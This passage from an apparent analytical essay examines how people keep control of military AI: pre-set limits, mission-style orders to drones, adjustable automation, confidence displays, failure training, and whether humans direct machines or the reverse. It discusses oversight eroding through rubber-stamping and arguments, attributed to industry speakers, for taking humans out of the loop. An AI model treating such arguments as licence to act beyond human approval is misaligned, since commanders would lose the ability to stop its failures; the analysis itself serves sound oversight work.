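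Setting limits in advance is the most promising arrangement for decisions that take only a few seconds, because it doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time. The evidence for it comes mainly from narrow tasks such as avoiding collisions with the ground. The published trials of combat drones have not compared broad orders with narrow ones, so they don't show how well pilots choose the limits.

### Command instead of control

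Hepworth and colleagues would go further and have commanders give machines orders much as they give them to people. They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it, and they propose "meaningful human command" instead. In Australian military doctrine, command carries responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over how others carry out orders.

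One model is mission command, which developed from Prussian army practice. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the intended result and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to choose the method. An order to a group of drones might be to keep enemy fighters away from a tanker until 14:30, stay on this side of the border, and withdraw if two drones are lost. The drones would determine how to carry it out. Boyd recommended the same kind of freedom for junior units that had trained together.

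That shared training is harder to reproduce in a machine. A good subordinate understands an order's purpose well enough to notice when the order no longer serves it, for example because the tanker has already left. General-purpose AI models can now reason about purpose too, so the proposal is more realistic than it was a few years ago. But a commander also needs to know how the system will behave when the purpose is ambiguous, and a few successful flights are little evidence of that. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that several principles of mission command suit machines only in some contexts.

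Accountability is a further difficulty. A human subordinate who ignores the limits can face a court martial, but nobody can punish a drone, so the commander has to answer for actions that may have been impossible to foresee. The contrast with control is also overstated, because someone who limits a weapon's targets, area and time exercises a kind of control without micromanaging. The proposal's main contribution is to direct attention to the quality of the order. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined operation, which can clarify the idea but can't show that it works.

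### Changing how much the machine does

The right level of automation can change during a battle. The Patriot's automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Adjustable automation lets the operator hand tasks to the machine or take them back. The system can also reassign tasks when it detects that the operator has too much or too little to do.

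Parasuraman and colleagues tested operator control in 2005 with a simulated game of capture the flag, in which one person supervised up to eight robots. Participants could give the robots automated "plays", steer them point by point, or do both. They generally won more often and more quickly when they could do both, probably because an operator can use a play for a routine situation and take over when the opponent does something the play doesn't fit.

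Wilson and Russell (2007) instead had the system decide when to help. Their participants supervised simulated drones while a neural network used physiological signals, such as brain activity, to detect overload and trigger help. Performance improved more than when help came at random times, so the benefit came partly from the timing. It improved most when the researchers set the trigger for each person. An air force would therefore have to calibrate such a system for every operator and check that it still worked when the operator was frightened and short of sleep.

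Taking a task back now and then can also keep an operator alert. In an experiment that Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy published in 1996, people who briefly did an automated task by hand were better at noticing failures after the automation resumed. This is easy to arrange during a long, quiet watch, but nobody would want to hand work back to a crew during an attack just to keep them in practice.

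Every change in the level of automation can cause confusion about who is doing what. An officer may believe that the system is waiting for approval when it has already switched to firing by itself. Changes are also most likely when the workload jumps and the officer has the least attention to spare for noticing them. A crew could reduce this risk by using only two or three settings, with a clear announcement of each change.

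Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate what happens when a machine's authority rises and falls automatically. In their imaginary operation, planners have an hour to weigh a cyberattack that would shut down a coastal city's air defences but might also cut hospitals' data links. The machine's authority changes at a rate of k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ, where T is the person's trust in the machine, S is how far the two share the same picture of the situation, σ is uncertainty about the environment, and the k values are the weights given to each.

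At the start, T is 0.40, S is 0.25 and σ is 0.35, and their k values are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25 respectively. The machine's authority therefore initially grows at a rate of (0.45 × 0.40) + (0.35 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.35) = 0.18. In the simulation, trust and authority rise for about 30 minutes. Then trust collapses, the machine abruptly loses its authority, and the expected military advantage turns negative.

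No people took part, and Maathuis and Cools assumed all the starting values. The model also makes military advantage depend partly on the machine's authority, so some of the loss follows from that assumption. Authority is supposed to fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but with the starting values for trust and shared awareness, it would still grow slightly even if σ were 1. The simulation can't show how a real team would behave, but it illustrates the plausible danger that a system that suddenly withdraws the machine's help will leave the person with all the work at the worst moment.

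### Asking for the person's judgement first

A display can hide the machine's answer until the officer has entered their own. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure followed bad advice less often when they answered before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that making people think before or while they used an AI's advice reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so crews may press for the feature to be switched off.

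Comparing a separate human answer with the machine's also shows which cases deserve more time. Suppose the machine identifies 90% of contacts correctly as friendly or hostile, an officer identifies 80% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 74% of contacts and be right about 97% of those. They will disagree on the other 26%, where the machine will be right 69% of the time. The officer can act quickly on the agreements and use the time saved to check the disagreements by asking another ship or making a radio call.

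If there is no time to look further, the officer does best in this example by accepting the machine's answer whenever the two disagree. That gives 90% accuracy, the same as the machine alone, so asking the officer adds nothing. The method also works less well if both rely on the same faulty track, because they will then agree on a wrong answer.

The delay need not be long, since the software can finish its analysis while the officer is still looking. The display must also make an exception for emergencies, so that a warning of an incoming missile appears immediately, without waiting for the officer to type "hostile".

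### Showing confidence and missing data

A display that showed how confident the software is and what evidence it used would give an officer something to check, which the label "hostile" alone does not. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a confidence display with 30 instructor pilots, who flew simulated approaches using an aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half were told only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The pilots with the changing display stalled significantly less often and were more likely to reverse their response when it wasn't working.

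On average, the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed found no significant benefit from showing people the system's confidence. McGuirl and Sarter's result may differ because their participants were experts, could see how the aircraft responded, and had a second chance to act. An officer deciding whether to fire has no second chance once the missile hits. The displayed confidence also has to match the real odds, or it will mislead the officer more than showing none would.

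Showing an officer what data is missing may be more useful than showing a confidence level, because the officer then knows where to look. On USS Gettysburg, for example, the display could have shown a warning beside any report of "no friendly reply" that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was failing. A planner looking at the building in Minab could have been shown when someone last compared the record with a recent image. Software can show dates easily, and they don't depend on a model's estimate of its own accuracy.

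Extra warnings take time to read, and crews ignore warnings that appear constantly. If half of all target records carry a notice that they are old, planners will soon stop noticing it. Designers would have to reserve the notice for records whose age could change the decision, and planners would need permission to delay a strike when the notice appears.

### Fewer and more distinct options

If the software showed three plans instead of 300, a battle manager with three minutes per problem, as in the July DASH trial, could spend a minute on each. That is enough time to consider how the weapon finds its target and what the weather is like.

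The three plans also need different weaknesses, so that one cloud can't defeat them all. The software should therefore show the best plan of each kind, even if it ranks three versions of one idea highest. One option should usually be to wait, because a list of only attacks leaves out what the captain facing the Iranian F-4s chose to do.

There is little direct evidence that this improves military decisions. Most experiments on the number of options have involved consumer choices, and when Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments, they found almost no average effect. A long list becomes a problem when the reader has three minutes and the plans look different but share a flaw, though its length alone is probably not harmful.

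A short list gives the software more influence, because the battle manager never sees the plans it leaves out. A commander could check the software's selection after a mission by having experienced planners examine a random sample of the rejected plans. If they often preferred a rejected plan, the engineers would need to change the ranking.

### Practising on the machine's failures

People who have only seen a machine succeed have little idea what its mistakes look like. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and let some of them see the aid fail. Those people checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly. However, the training didn't fully protect them against following a wrong diagnosis, and the sample was small.

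In a related method, airport software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags during real screening, then notifies the screener that the image was a test. This gives screeners practice with a rare event and shows supervisors how many of the images they miss. An air force could similarly plant wrong labels in exercises, including some that leave only ten seconds to respond. Doing so during live operations would be reckless, because a crew might fire on a friendly jet deliberately mislabelled as a missile.

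Directive 3000.09 requires the services to train operators in a system's limitations under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to interfere. It doesn't specify how many failures operators should see. Too many would teach them to overrule a reliable system, so the training should also include plenty of correct answers, and instructors should score operators on both accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. This training takes up flying or simulator hours, and it covers only failures that somebody has already thought of.

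### Centaurs and minotaurs

All these arrangements assume that a person should direct the machine. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, called a human-machine team of this kind a centaur, after the mythical creature with a human head and a horse's body. He took the term from chess, where people playing with computers could once beat computers playing alone. In *Centaur Warfighting* (2016), he gives the human three roles: operating the weapon, making moral judgements, and stopping the weapon when it fails.

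The strongest part of his case is giving a person the role of stopping failures. A person who misidentifies an aircraft makes one mistake, while a flaw in a drone's software may exist in every drone of that type and cause the same mistake many times in an hour. Somebody outside the system can notice the pattern and stop all the drones without being better than the software at identifying aircraft.

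In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke predict the reverse, with AI directing people. They call these teams minotaurs, after the creature with a bull's head and a human body. Their best argument is that machines have advanced quickly at planning and analysis, while robots still struggle with physical jobs that soldiers find easy, such as searching a ruined building. If a machine gives better orders and the orders save soldiers' lives, commanders will find it hard to justify using a worse human planner.

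Developments since 2016 support their forecast for planning. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner rarely helps in an ordinary game, and in the September DASH trial the best tool produced valid plans about twice as often as people did. But the argument that machines will need human bodies is weaker in the air, because AI agents can already fly fighters as well as plan. Air forces may therefore end up with uncrewed aircraft where armies end up with minotaurs. The people most likely to take orders from software are those who refuel, arm and repair the aircraft, or fly the missions that still need a crew.

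Scharre's argument is stronger when applied to aims. A chess program never has to weigh winning against the harm it would cause, but a commander has to decide how many civilian deaths to risk for a target. People can keep that decision even if software plans every mission, provided they make it before planning starts and can check whether the plans follow it.

A team can also become a minotaur without anyone choosing it. If a battle manager approves the software's top plan every time, the software in effect directs the crews, even though the battle manager is formally in charge. An air force could detect this by recording how often battle managers depart from the top plan and whether their changes improve it. If they very rarely changed the plan, that would be reassuring only if the alternatives they rejected were usually worse.

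### Airmen's trust and faster opponents

In 2026 much of the public discussion in the United States was about whether airmen would trust these systems. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force Secretary who rode in the AI-controlled X-62A, was optimistic about the machines, and *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026) quotes him comparing them with human operators. Kendall also regards simulations and exercises as the key to operators' trust in drone wingmen, according to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026).

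Exercises are a sensible place to begin, because pilots can see the drone make mistakes without anyone dying. But an exercise can build too much trust if its scenarios are easy. Brigadier General Valpiani's doubts about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of real war apply here too. Exercises should include situations the drone handles badly, so that pilots learn when to rely on it.

In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot who has flown with the new drones says that one keystroke changed the job from pilot to "something like a dog handler". Test pilots normally stop when an aircraft does something unexpected, but an AI agent may do so because it has found a better move. The pilot wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising agents. It would rate each task by how hard it is for the agent and consider how much attention the operator can spare.

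Such a manual would need numbers that the Air Force can get only from many flights. If one surprising manoeuvre in 20 is a fault, a pilot who stops them all gives up 19 good moves to prevent one bad one. That is worthwhile if the bad move might be a collision and the good ones gain a slightly better position, but not if the good moves save aircraft and the fault only wastes fuel. The pilot can't work this out during a fight, so the manual would have to say in advance which surprises to stop.

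Company executives put more weight on speed. At a conference in September 2026, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons to counter drones, argued that trust is crucial when a threat leaves only seconds to respond. He expects people to be in the loop at first, but eventually to start the system and then stay outside the loop (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). Other panellists warned of fast, reckless enemy AI agents that may operate with less oversight. The speakers sell defence technology, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but a swarm of drones could arrive faster than a person can approve each shot.

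How much an opponent gains by skipping human approval depends on the decision. Saving 20 seconds may win an exchange of missiles, but it gains almost nothing in an attack on a fixed building. When speed matters, a defender can match the opponent's by setting limits for its software beforehand, without giving the software the same freedom elsewhere. An opponent who removes all checks is also more likely to shoot down its own aircraft. Its software may also be easier to trigger, and cheap decoys could make it fire its missiles before the real attack begins.
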